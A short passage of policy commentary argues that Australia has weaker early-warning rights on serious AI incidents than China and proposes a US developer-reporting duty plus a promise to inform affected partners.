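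A duty to report would have helped Australia more. The partners' November declaration on AI supply chains does not even contain a duty to consult, while the United States and China are setting up a channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. On paper, China may soon have a better claim to an early warning than Australia does. Australia has close intelligence ties with Washington, but through them it can learn only what the US government knows, which may be little if developers are slow to report. Fixing this would take both a law requiring developers to tell their own government about serious incidents within days and an American promise to inform any partner whose systems are affected. Neither would give partners a say over training or release, so Washington could agree to both and keep its final authority.
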